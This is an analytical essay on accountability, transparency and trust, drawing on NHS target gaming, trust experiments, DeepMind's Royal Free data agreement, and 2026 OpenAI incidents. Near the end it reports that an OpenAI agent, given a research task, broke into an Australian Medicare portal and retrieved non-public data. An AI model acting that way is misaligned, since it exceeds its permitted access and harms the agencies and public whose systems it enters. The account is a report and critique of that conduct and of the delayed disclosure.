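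The bill is one of many plans for outside assessment. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys state and federal legislation, executive actions and industry proposals. The Center's companion article, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important risks, or protect AI companies more than the public. Audits could also turn into box-ticking. A developer could then answer a question about teenagers' safety by citing a favourable report on subversion, and many people would not notice that the assessors had never studied teenagers.

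## Health-service targets in England, and whether checking damages trust

O'Neill argues that demands for evidence can do harm, by drawing people away from their work and giving them reasons to be less honest about it. Comparing English and Scottish hospitals is one way to test this. From 2001 the government rated English hospitals publicly, largely on whether they met targets, and managers of badly rated hospitals risked losing their jobs. Scotland ran a similar health service without such ratings.

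### O'Neill's objection to targets and openness

O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, criticises what she calls the new accountability, in which governments and regulators set detailed targets for schools, hospitals and police forces and published the results. She argues that each profession has an aim, such as caring for patients, that no set of targets fully captures. Officials choose measures partly because they are easy to collect. Once money and reputations depend on those measures, professionals have a reason to improve them even when this does not advance the profession's aim. A hospital, for example, has a reason to concentrate on whichever procedures shorten its waiting list fastest, even if other patients need treatment more.

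Some requirements also conflict. Hospitals had to put emergencies first, but faced criticism if they postponed routine operations, and they had too little spare capacity for both. O'Neill thinks conflicts like this encourage evasion. The public then blames doctors and teachers for responding to incentives that the government imposed.

O'Neill's second complaint is that openness removes secrecy but may encourage deception, which she thinks is the greater threat to trust. People who know that everything they write will become public may distort the truth, as when a head teacher writes a bland reference that omits a pupil's faults.

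People reported less trust in professionals during the same years that accountability grew, which O'Neill calls one of the most startling facts in the field in her 2009 talk on audit. This is weak evidence that checking causes distrust, since scandals or a more hostile press could also have lowered trust, and falling trust could have led governments to check more. The reported fall may also overstate any real loss of trust. O'Neill points out in the lectures that people who tell pollsters they distrust hospital consultants still want their operations and get cross at delays. Wilson, who spoke on a panel with her in 2008, was not convinced that public trust had declined, although he thought people had probably become more suspicious of politicians' motives and language.

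The poll figures count against the claim that more accountability would restore public confidence, but they don't measure whether checking makes professionals less trustworthy. In *New cynics will never flourish*, a review of the lectures, the philosopher Warnock (2002) takes O'Neill to be saying that constant checking may make people behave worse, and agrees. O'Neill is more cautious. In 2009 she said that some popular forms of accountability "perhaps" increase untrustworthiness, and called for research on which forms improve conduct.

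### Nguyen's two arguments

O'Neill's worry about openness is that experts will hide their real reasons behind invented ones. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen thinks that they may also stop acting on their real reasons. Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, concentrates on arrangements that let the general public assess experts' work. His first argument has four steps:

1. Public transparency requires experts to justify their actions to non-experts.
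2. Non-experts cannot grasp many of the experts' actual reasons.
3. Experts therefore come under pressure to give reasons that non-experts can grasp.
4. This pressure distorts what experts say and do, to varying degrees.

A skilled paediatrician, for example, can tell at a glance that a baby is ill from its colour, movement and eye contact, but may be unable to fully explain her judgement. If she has to justify it on a form, she could admit the baby to hospital and make up a reason that fits the official criteria. If someone checks the forms against test results, she may admit only babies who really meet the criteria. Eventually she may stop looking for anything else. Nguyen calls these three responses deception, limitation and guidance. Deception doesn't change how she treats patients, but through guidance she can lose the skill that made her worth consulting.

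Charities had a similar experience with the rating service Charity Navigator, which for years relied heavily on how little each charity spent on staff and administration. Donors, including Nguyen, thought this was sensible, but it pushed charities to cut staff and overheads so far that they worked less well. Administrators at American law schools at first weighed a magazine's rankings against other values, but according to research that Nguyen cites, most had apparently made the rankings their main goal within a decade.

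Nguyen's second argument concerns communities:

1. Some reasons are available only to members of a community, often because they depend on shared experience.
2. Outsiders therefore cannot grasp many of the reasons on which members act.
3. Transparency requires members to justify themselves in terms available to outsiders.
4. This requirement distorts what members say and do.

Nguyen's example is a university support programme for LGBTQ+ students. Its staff wanted to set up spaces for those students only. University administrators understood the reasons in outline, but gave them much less weight than the risk of discriminating against others. He thinks that people who had lived with the same harassment would have grasped how strong the reasons were.

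The administrators may instead have fully understood how much the spaces mattered and still thought that excluding other students was wrong. Outsiders can also give weight to a reason they do not feel themselves by believing people who do. Nguyen accepts this, but replies that the outsiders are then trusting the community instead of making it transparent.

The first argument is weakest where non-experts can recognise a good result. People can see that a bridge has stayed up without understanding engineering. Nguyen accepts this, but warns that non-experts often pick a bad test because they don't know what they are missing. A patient knows whether she waited three months or twelve for an operation, but she can't easily tell whether the surgeon should have treated someone else first.

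The fourth step in each argument also assumes that any change is for the worse. Nguyen himself describes how philosophy departments kept favouring white men when they relied on an intuitive sense of who was "good at philosophy", and says it took plain numbers to expose such biases. If experts' real reasons include prejudice or self-interest, pressure to abandon those reasons can improve their decisions. The premises show at most that transparency puts experts under pressure. Whether transparency leaves patients better or worse off depends on what the experts would have done without it.

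### Star ratings and gaming

The English ratings covered NHS trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals and ambulance services. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that each trust received between zero and three stars every year from 2001 to 2005. The rating combined about 50 measures but depended most on a few key targets, several of them about waiting times.

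Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call the system "targets and terror" and compare it with Soviet production targets. They say it assumes that the measured part of the work can stand for the whole and that gaming will stay acceptably low. Gaming can mean meeting a target in a way that defeats its purpose, or letting work slip where no target applies. For example, family doctors had a target to see patients within 48 hours, and in many places patients could no longer book further ahead than that. A voter raised the target with Tony Blair during the 2005 election campaign.

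Whether people game a target depends partly on what they are like. Bevan and Hood describe four types. "Saints" report their own failures, while "honest triers" don't volunteer their failures but don't disguise them either. "Reactive gamers" share the government's aims but will game a target if they have a reason and an opportunity. The rarest type, "rational maniacs", reject those aims and falsify records to hide what they are doing.

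Honest triers could turn into reactive gamers. Suppose two hospitals each treat 90% of their patients on time and need 95% to keep their stars. One reports 90%, loses a star and has its chief executive replaced. The other alters some dates, reports 96% and keeps its stars. Managers elsewhere can see that the dishonest hospital did better. If this happens often enough, checking makes people less trustworthy, as O'Neill feared.

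Some trusts did game the system. Bevan and Hood cite a 2001 report in which the National Audit Office, which examines public spending, found that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patients' records. In 2003 the Audit Commission, another public auditor, reported that spot checks at 41 trusts had found deliberate misreporting at three and errors in at least one measure at 19.

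Gaming did more damage at Bristol Eye Hospital, even though the figures there could be accurate. The hospital met its target for appointments for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. A senior doctor there told members of Parliament that about 25 patients had lost vision over two years as a result.

Ambulance services had to reach 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. About a third of ambulance trusts "corrected" some response times to bring them under the limit. For example, a service that reached 70% of these calls in time and another 6% within the next thirty seconds could record the late arrivals as 7 minutes 59 seconds, report 76%, and meet the target without reaching anyone sooner. Services also classed different shares of calls as most urgent, from fewer than 10% in some places to more than half in others, so their results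 were hard to compare even when the times were right.

### England compared with Scotland

The share of patients in England who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. The fall alone doesn't show that the ratings caused it, since the government was also spending much more on health. Comparing England with the rest of the United Kingdom helps. REF's *Using targets and incentives to improve the quality of public services*, an account of Bevan's work written for a national assessment of university research, describes the four countries' health services as very similar except in how governments ran them.

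Carol Propper, Matt Sutton, Carolyn Whitnall and Frank Windmeijer made the comparison with Scotland in a 2008 paper, *Did "Targets and Terror" Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* They looked at the shares of people on waiting lists for planned treatment who had waited more than six, nine and twelve months, before and after the English policy began. Their method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts Scotland's change from England's:

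effect = (England after − England before) − (Scotland after − Scotland before).

Suppose that 25% of people on each country's list had waited more than six months, and that the share then fell to 5% in England and 20% in Scotland. England's share would have fallen by 20 percentage points and Scotland's by 5, so the estimated effect of the ratings would be a fall of 15 percentage points. Subtracting Scotland's change removes the effect of anything that changed waits equally in both countries, such as a new surgical technique. The estimate assumes that, without the ratings, England's share would have fallen by as much as Scotland's.

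Propper and colleagues found that long waits fell in England relative to Scotland whether they used published or unpublished figures, though the size of the difference depended on which they used. In a second study, published in 2010, they looked for the side effects critics had predicted and found little sign that hospitals had neglected less closely monitored work or that patients left hospital in worse health.

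These results conflict less with the evidence of gaming than they seem to. The 6,000 improperly changed records would be about 0.6% of a national waiting list of roughly a million people. Auditors probably missed some cases, but misreporting would have to have been far more common to explain most of the fall. The harm to the 25 patients in Bristol is also compatible with the second study, because one hospital can do serious harm without changing a national average. The journalist Nicholas Timmins, quoted in an LSE account of Bevan's research, had "no doubt" that targets and terror worked in England by making managers concentrate on waiting times.

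The ambulance evidence is less reliable. In 2009 Gwyn Bevan and Richard Hamblin compared the countries of the United Kingdom, which all had the same target for responding to urgent calls. England, the only one to make the target part of a public rating, met it, while the others missed it by wide margins. This suggests that the threat to managers' reputations mattered, but English services also had the most to gain from altering their recorded response times, so their real lead was probably smaller than the reported one.

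None of these studies measured how trustworthy doctors and managers were before 2001. A hospital without a waiting-time target has little reason to falsify its waiting times, so more falsification under the ratings does not prove that managers had become less trustworthy. The ratings may only have revealed what some of them were willing to do under pressure. But either explanation is a reason to be cautious about a hospital's figures.

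### Trust and control in the laboratory

Experiments can separate the effect of control from other things that happen in a hospital. In 1995 Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe published an experiment, now known as the investment game, in which nobody checked anyone. Each person in one room received $10 and could send any part of it to an anonymous stranger in another room. The experimenters tripled the money sent, and the stranger chose how much to return. A stranger who cared only about money would return nothing, so a sender who expected this would send nothing.

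In fact, 30 of 32 senders sent something. They sent $5.16 on average and got back $4.66, so they lost 50 cents on average. A second group, who saw a summary of these results before playing, sent $5.36 on average and got back $6.46. In 2011, Noel Johnson and Alexandra Mislin combined the results of 162 versions of the game and found that senders typically sent about half their money and strangers returned about 37% of what they received. When the experimenters triple the money, senders get back about $1.11 for each dollar sent. Many people are therefore somewhat trustworthy when nobody is checking, and control could in principle make them less so.

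Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested that possibility in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). One participant, the agent, had 120 points and decided how many to give to another, the principal, who received two points for each one given. Before the agent decided, the principal chose whether to impose a minimum. A selfish agent would give nothing without a minimum and exactly the minimum with one, so imposing one should always have left the principal better off.

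When the minimum was 10 points, agents gave an average of about 23 points if left free and 17.5 if controlled. Control therefore cut the principal's earnings from about 46 points to 35. When the minimum was 5, control roughly halved what agents gave. Many of those who gave less said they saw control as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom.

Whether control pays depends on how many agents are selfish. Suppose that a share s of agents are selfish, the minimum is m, and everyone else gives d points less when controlled. The principal gains from control if

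sm > (1 − s)d, or s > d / (m + d).

If m and d are both 10, control is worthwhile only when more than half the agents are selfish. If m is 20 and d is still 10, the threshold falls to a third. A strict rule can therefore be worth imposing even on people who would resent it, if enough others would do nothing without it.

Control did less harm in later experiments. In 2012 Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner reported four repetitions with 476 participants, using the two lower minimums. Agents still resented control somewhat, but usually not enough to make it backfire, and most principals chose to impose it. Wendelin Schnedler and Radovan Vadovic found in 2011 that control did less damage when it was not aimed at one agent, or when it protected something the principal already owned. A manager who inspects every department's accounts each year should therefore cause less offence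 than one who suddenly asks for a single employee's receipts.

These experiments test only part of O'Neill's argument. Falk and Kosfeld's principals imposed a minimum but did not ask for evidence. Their agents were anonymous and had no patients, professional standards or specialist knowledge. The drop from 23 points to 17.5 suggests that people who feel distrusted may be less generous. The experiments did not test whether checks would lead a paediatrician to stop using her judgement or a hospital manager to alter a date.

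### Intelligent accountability in an eye hospital

Nguyen does not want to abolish transparency, which he says exposes corruption, bias and incompetence. He thinks it is most justified when experts are likely to be corrupt and the people checking them are careful and well-intentioned, and most harmful when skilled, well-meaning experts answer to people who are ignorant or in a hurry. He prefers occasional investigations to constant monitoring, and thinks checking does less damage when other experts do it, because they are less likely to misunderstand. But the public then has to trust those experts, who may come to side with the profession they oversee. He concludes that any arrangement will sacrifice something.

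O'Neill's alternative is "intelligent accountability", in which institutions would keep some freedom to run themselves within a framework of financial and other reporting. They would describe their successes and failures to independent people with enough time and experience to assess the evidence and report on it. In her talk on audit, she adds that the results should help non-experts decide whom to trust, so giving professionals a proper audit and everyone else publicity would not be enough.

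She leaves the details to each field. At Bristol Eye Hospital, two eye specialists from another city could have visited without warning and drawn 50 patients at random from everyone under the hospital's care, including those waiting for follow-ups. If one patient in ten had been dangerously overdue, the sample would have had about a 99.5% chance of including at least one of them.

The visitors could have asked the staff to explain each delay and telephoned some of the patients. They could then have published a signed, two-page account in plain English and answered questions from patients. O'Neill thinks people can place trust well when they can trace a claim to a particular source and do some checking, as a patient could here. A patient would have learned nothing about follow-ups from a table showing that the hospital had met its target for new appointments.

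Such visits take up specialists' time, and two teams might judge the same hospital differently. A specialist may hesitate to criticise colleagues she will meet again, and managers may ignore even a thoughtful report if doing so has no consequences for them. The comparisons with other parts of the United Kingdom suggest that public ratings and the threat of dismissal helped to cut long waits, and O'Neill offers no evidence that gentler methods would have worked as well.

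The English targets helped most with planned operations. Patients had been waiting far too long, a shorter wait was valuable in itself, and auditors could check reported waits against the hospital's records. Targets were more dangerous where staff could meet them by taking time from other patients, as happened in Bristol. They also encouraged dishonesty where an organisation, such as an ambulance service, recorded its own results and could avoid a penalty by altering them slightly.

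A government could therefore keep a few targets for results that patients can recognise, have outsiders audit the figures, and send specialists to examine the rest. Bevan and Hood also suggest making checks less predictable. A hospital that knows inspectors will count only new appointments can neglect follow-ups without being caught, but it is more likely to be caught if inspectors might ask to see any patient's record.

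## DeepMind's hospital app and what trustworthy development requires beyond claims

In 2015 the Royal Free, an NHS trust that runs three London hospitals, began giving DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind was building Streams, a phone app that alerts doctors when a blood test suggests acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. It later offered unusual means of scrutiny, including reviewers who could criticise it in public and a proposed log of how it used the data. But nobody had told the patients that DeepMind would hold their records, and in 2017 a regulator ruled that the Royal Free had broken data-protection law.

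### The 2015 agreement

Powles and Hodson (2017), in *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms*, trace the project to July 2015, when doctors at the Royal Free approached DeepMind about developing software. That September the Royal Free signed an eight-page agreement with Google's British subsidiary. Sharp, Davies and Dingemans (2024), in the Court of Appeal judgment *Prismall v Google*, report that the Royal Free transferred five years of records in October 2015 and that a live feed continued until September 2017. The records covered admissions, discharges, X-rays and blood tests, and some contained notes that staff had typed.

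Besides a kidney app, the agreement let DeepMind build tools for diagnosis and decision support "across a range of diagnoses and organ systems". When DeepMind announced Streams in February 2016, it did not mention how many records it held. New Scientist magazine revealed the extent of the data two months later. In November 2016 the Royal Free and DeepMind replaced the agreement with two longer ones that expressly restricted disclosing the data or combining it with other data. Doctors began using Streams in February 2017.

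On 3 July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data-protection law in Britain, announced a finding against the Royal Free, not DeepMind. According to WiredGov's *Royal Free* (2017), one of several failings was that the Royal Free had not adequately told patients it would use their data to test the app. The Royal Free was legally the data controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and DeepMind only processed the data for it. DeepMind still publicly admitted that it had got things wrong. The ICO imposed no fine, as A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* notes, and Streams could keep using the data once the Royal Free had signed an undertaking to change its practices.

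### Nine reviewers and a tamper-evident log

On the day it announced Streams, DeepMind also announced a panel of nine independent, unpaid reviewers, all prominent people in technology and medicine. AI Business' *Responsible AI Needs Radical Transparency* reports that they had a budget for their own investigations, published an annual report and signed no confidentiality agreement. They were freer to publish their findings than the assessors OpenAI admitted in 2026, who had to let the company redact their reports.

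Powles and Hodson were unimpressed because DeepMind had picked the reviewers and could be expected to pick people who broadly agreed with it. By the end of January 2017, the panel had published no minutes and raised no concerns in public. But it later showed some independence when it asked, in its 2018 report, how far DeepMind's health team could resist if Google's parent company told it to break a promise.

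That November, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google and that the panel would end. DeepMind had promised that patients' data would "never be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". The move did not break this promise, since Google staff could run the app without linking its data to anything else, and DeepMind said the hospitals would keep control of the data. But the promise had reassured people partly because DeepMind was separate from Google and had reviewers watching it, and both the separation and the review would now end. The reviewers could object to such a change but could not stop it.

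The log was a more technical answer to the same doubts. *Trust, confidence and Verifiable Data Audit* (Suleyman and Laurie, March 2017) proposed a record of data use that nobody could secretly alter. Digital Health News' *Google's DeepMind building health data audit tool to counter transparency fears* reports that hospitals would be able to see when, how and why DeepMind used their data, and that DeepMind planned to develop the log that year. An entry might record that the software had compared a patient's blood test with an earlier one to look for kidney injury. If 1,000 test results arrived in a day and the log showed 1,400 comparisons, the hospital could ask about the extra 400.

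Like the audit of the translation company, the log could miss a copy of the records on an undisclosed server. It would also record whatever reason the software gave for each use, so an entry marked "direct care" would prove only that somebody had chosen that label. By March 2017 DeepMind had held the records for well over a year, and a new log could not cover that period.

DeepMind designed the log mainly for hospitals. Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues describe a research system called VAMS that also lets individuals check who has accessed their data. Powles and Hodson welcomed the idea of letting patients do this, but pointed out that whoever ran the system would keep control. A patient might discover that DeepMind had used her blood test but be unable to make the company stop.

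### What checking settled

People checked several claims about Streams, with mixed results.

| Claim | Who checked it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The data centre was secure | NHS Digital, the health service's information agency | Upheld after an on-site visit |
| DeepMind designed the app with made-up data | A High Court judge, from written statements | Accepted, but never tested at a trial |
| The Royal Free could test the app on patients' records without telling them more than it had | The ICO | Found wanting |
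| Testing the app was part of patients' direct care | The ICO, the National Data Guardian and the Royal Free's solicitors | The ICO and the Guardian rejected it, and the solicitors accepted it |
| Google would never link the records to its own products | Nobody could | A promise about the future |
| The benefits justified using everyone's records | Nobody could | A judgement about what matters most |

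The dispute over direct care was the most important, because doctors may usually share a patient's records for that patient's own care without asking. Powles and Hodson argued that direct care could not justify sharing everyone's records. By the Royal Free's own figures, kidney injury affects about one in six hospital in-patients, so as many as five sixths would never need the app. The records also included people who had left the hospital for good and some who had died.

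DeepMind replied in a May 2017 letter, which Kun (2018) printed in full in *Editorial DeepMind*, that nobody can predict who will develop kidney injury. A healthy 25-year-old can get it after appendicitis, and her doctor will then need her old test results immediately. Hospitals and family doctors keep old records for this reason, often on a supplier's computers.

This is a good argument for storing everyone's records in an app that doctors are using, but a weaker one for the 16 months before they were using it. Google said it had tested Streams on the data of only 200 to 300 patients. If so, the tests used data from at most about one patient in 5,300, and it is hard to see why DeepMind needed everyone else's identifiable records so early. The patients' lawyers cited an ICO letter to argue that the tests had used all 1.6 million records. That would explain why DeepMind had them, but would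 mean it had used far more people's data without telling them. The Court of Appeal did not need to decide which figure was right.

The Royal Free's solicitors concluded in May 2018 that testing could count as direct care and that the hospitals therefore had not breached their duty of confidence. The National Data Guardian, who advises on the confidentiality of health data, disagreed. They differed over what "direct care" means, so a better log or another search of the servers would not have resolved their disagreement.

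### What the app was for

DeepMind and the Royal Free had a good aim, which was to speed up alerts for acute kidney injury. Doctors link the condition to 40,000 deaths a year in the UK, and faster alerts could prevent some of them. But the project had other aims too. In January 2016 the two signed a memorandum about a much broader partnership. The memorandum, which became public only after a freedom of information request, listed "reputational gain" among the Royal Free's reasons. Powles and Hodson say DeepMind chiefly wanted data for machine-learning research. In October 2015 DeepMind had also sought ethical approval to use machine learning to predict kidney injury. It received the approval but did not pursue the project.

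DeepMind was open about some of its ambitions. In its letter, it points out that Mustafa Suleyman, one of its founders, told the Guardian in February 2016 that the company hoped to work on other conditions, such as sepsis. It also says that the 2015 agreement required it to follow the Royal Free's instructions and let the hospitals audit it on its premises. Powles and Hodson gave little weight to assurances about DeepMind's intentions, because a contract limits a company even after its intentions change.

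Another verifiable claim would have fixed part of this problem. If DeepMind had announced in 2015 that it was allowed to use these records only for kidney alerts, anyone with the contract could have seen that this was false. The parties would then have had to correct the statement or narrow the contract, as they did a year later.

But no such claim could show whether a public hospital should give one company a head start in learning from its patients' records, or what the health service should get in return. Powles and Hodson suggested a share in any resulting products, or free use of them. DeepMind denied having a head start, arguing that companies such as IBM had worked in the field for years. Even if both sides had agreed about the head start, they could still have disagreed about what return was fair.

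### The say patients had

Participation means that people affected by a decision can influence it before it is final. Patients had no influence over the 2015 agreement because they did not know about it. The Royal Free publicized their right to opt out only in May 2016, after the New Scientist report. That September, DeepMind held a public meeting where 150 people could question its staff. Many companies do less, but the meeting came almost a year after the transfer.

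According to its letter, asking for consent was neither required nor practical for such a large hospital system. That is partly right, since a hospital could hardly run its laboratory if every patient could veto the software. But informing patients is much easier than getting each one's signature. When hospitals around Bristol linked their records in 2015, they mailed information to everyone in the area and let people opt out.

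The Royal Free could have made a verifiable claim such as "We wrote to every patient in August and removed those who objected." If true, patients would have had notice, but their only choice would still have been to accept the whole plan or leave it. Powles and Hodson proposed a compromise: DeepMind would receive old records only for patients who had taken the relevant blood test. DeepMind considered this unsafe because doctors might need the history of someone they had not tested before. Patients could have helped weigh that danger against the loss of privacy, but only if someone had asked them while the plan could still change.

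### What patients could do afterwards

Recourse is a way to get a decision reviewed, stopped or put right. After 2016 a patient could opt out or complain to the ICO. In the most ambitious attempt at recourse, a patient named Andrew Prismall sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of everyone whose records they had received. English law let him represent people who had never heard of the case, so the class size of 1.6 million does not show how many people felt wronged.

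The size of the class was also his main problem. Everyone in such a claim must have the same interest in it, so each of the 1.6 million needed a realistic prospect of winning. The courts therefore considered the person with the weakest claim, an imaginary patient who had made one brief visit to hospital, left only trivial information in the records and already told the public about it. The High Court decided in 2023 that this person's claim would fail, so the whole claim failed. The Court of Appeal agreed in December 2024. *Representative actions for mis-use of private information* (Evans, 2024) quotes that court's view that such claims will always be "very difficult to bring".

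Sharp and colleagues stressed that they were not deciding whether individual patients had valid claims. Both sides accepted that some might succeed, if it was not too late to bring them. But suppose a patient could win £500 and would have to risk £10,000 in legal costs. She would be foolish to sue even if she was sure to be believed. The same would be true of each patient suing alone, even if all 1.6 million could win that amount, a total of £800 million.

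More verifiable claims would have done little to help these patients, because nobody disputed that the Royal Free had transferred the records without their knowledge. They needed a cheaper way to sue, or a public body that would sue for them.

### What the law required

The law already covered much of what went wrong. The ICO found breaches of the Data Protection Act. A separate law allows hospitals to share confidential records without consent in certain circumstances if they apply for approval, but the Royal Free did not apply. DeepMind also had to register Streams as a medical device, and did so in August 2016, though Powles and Hodson say that live tests had begun in December 2015.

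Further claims would have helped most with this kind of fault. The claim "We have approval to share these records without consent" is easy to check, because the approval either exists or does not. But in 2015, no one had to show such approval to the public. The ICO's finding came 21 months after the agreement, so even a sound law left patients unprotected for most of the time DeepMind was receiving their data.

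The Royal Free did carry out a privacy impact assessment, a review of a project's risks to people's privacy. But it started the assessment nine days after signing the agreement and did not consider the five years of old records. DeepMind argued that it often makes sense to do this work once the terms are settled. However, medConfidential (2017), which campaigns for the privacy of health records, noted that DeepMind had indicated it had not read the assessment. Even so, "We assessed the privacy risks" would have been a verifiable claim, and more or less true.

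### Whether everything can be restated as a claim

Brundage and colleagues listed values, participation, recourse and law as parts of trustworthy development that verifiable claims don't cover. Someone who considers claims central could answer that the list is unnecessary. If the Royal Free's assessment was poor, the remedy is a more exact claim, such as "We assessed the risks to every group of patients before signing, and changed the contract as a result." Participation could become "A committee of patients approved the plan", and recourse "An independent person decides every complaint within 30 days." Even values could become claims about what a company has turned down, such as a profitable use of the data.

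This answer captures much of what trustworthy development requires. It makes vague virtues specific enough to test. An auditor could read the committee's minutes, or submit 20 complaints and time the replies. Without such checks, a company could set up a committee that never meets and call it participation.

A smaller case shows what verifiable claims can miss. Suppose a man borrows his neighbour's car every night without asking. He logs each journey, refills the tank and gives her an accurate statement. She can verify every claim he makes, but she still has reason to object because the decision to lend the car was hers. His decision to take it lacks legitimacy, meaning that he had no right to make it.

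Adding the claim "The owner agreed" to the list would expose the fault, because checking would show that the claim is false. But he can't fix the fault by improving the log. He has to ask her and accept her answer. A claim that she agreed is evidence of her permission and can't replace it. Similarly, a true statement that a committee of patients can reject a plan is useful only because the committee has that power.

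The man would also probably leave that claim off his list, just as a developer can leave out whatever it would rather not discuss. A patient whose complaint has gone unanswered for 30 days needs a regulator or a court that can give orders, because a second claim about complaints would not help her.

Values also matter because no list of claims can cover every situation. DeepMind's promise about Google accounts did not say what should happen to the reviewers if Google took over the app. Baier's point about discretion applies here, since patients were relying on whoever would make that decision to care about their interests when no written promise covered them.

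### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

Disclosing a failure gives people a chance to seek recourse, but they may lose that chance if the disclosure comes late. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, during an internal test in which OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out a timeline from almost 100 pages of messages that the government released in November.

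| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| 12 August | By now OpenAI's security team has documented the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible, keeps for security tips from the public |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline |
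| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces it |

OpenAI therefore waited at least 29 days after finding the breach before telling the agency. It said it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Some delay was reasonable, since OpenAI found the breach in a review of billions of agent runs and a false alarm would have wasted the agency's time. But the weakness stayed open throughout, and once told, the agency's staff needed only five days to confirm it. A short warning in August would have let them start much sooner.

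The harm appears to have been small. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records, only aggregate statistics and internal file names. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". OpenAI also deserves some credit for disclosing a breach that Australia had not noticed. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that an inquiry would examine how the country's security agencies missed it and whether OpenAI could face criminal charges.

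The government also influenced when the public found out about the breach. Nine days passed between OpenAI's email and the news reaching the prime minister's office, and one official planned to ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything about the breach without the other's consent. Australians had to rely on a company and a government that each had reasons to manage the announcement.

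OpenAI has since promised to be quicker. According to news reports, a ministerial adviser quoted in the released emails said OpenAI would publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. Twelve business days from 12 August would have been 28 August, almost two weeks before OpenAI's email. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI meets such a deadline only if they know when the period began, and OpenAI decides when an incident is ready.

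### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, and calls its safety promises deceptive. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem that every major AI developer had identified. He said OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with it, including publishing technical and independent reports.

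No court has ruled on the allegations. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state claims that OpenAI broke a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, partly by making misleading statements about how safely it develops and tests its models. The state also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, which in California means a harm to a community or to a considerable number of people.

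This kind of lawsuit avoids the obstacle that defeated Prismall. Bonta is suing for the public, so he does not have to show that 1.6 million people each have a claim. He can also seek more than compensation, and he is asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, and to impose a penalty of $2,500 for each violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents he cites as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000 for each defendant, so an order to change would probably matter much more to OpenAI.

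The suit could also affect how candid developers are. The figure of 80 comes from OpenAI's own reports to Bonta's office and does not mean anyone has confirmed 80 separate attacks. The test for costly promises applies to admissions too. If admitting an incident costs $1 million and being caught hiding it costs $10 million, a company that cares only about money will admit it only if the chance of being caught is above 10%. Australia's agencies had not noticed the Medicare breach in the 83 days before OpenAI's email, so the chance may well be below 10% for some incidents.
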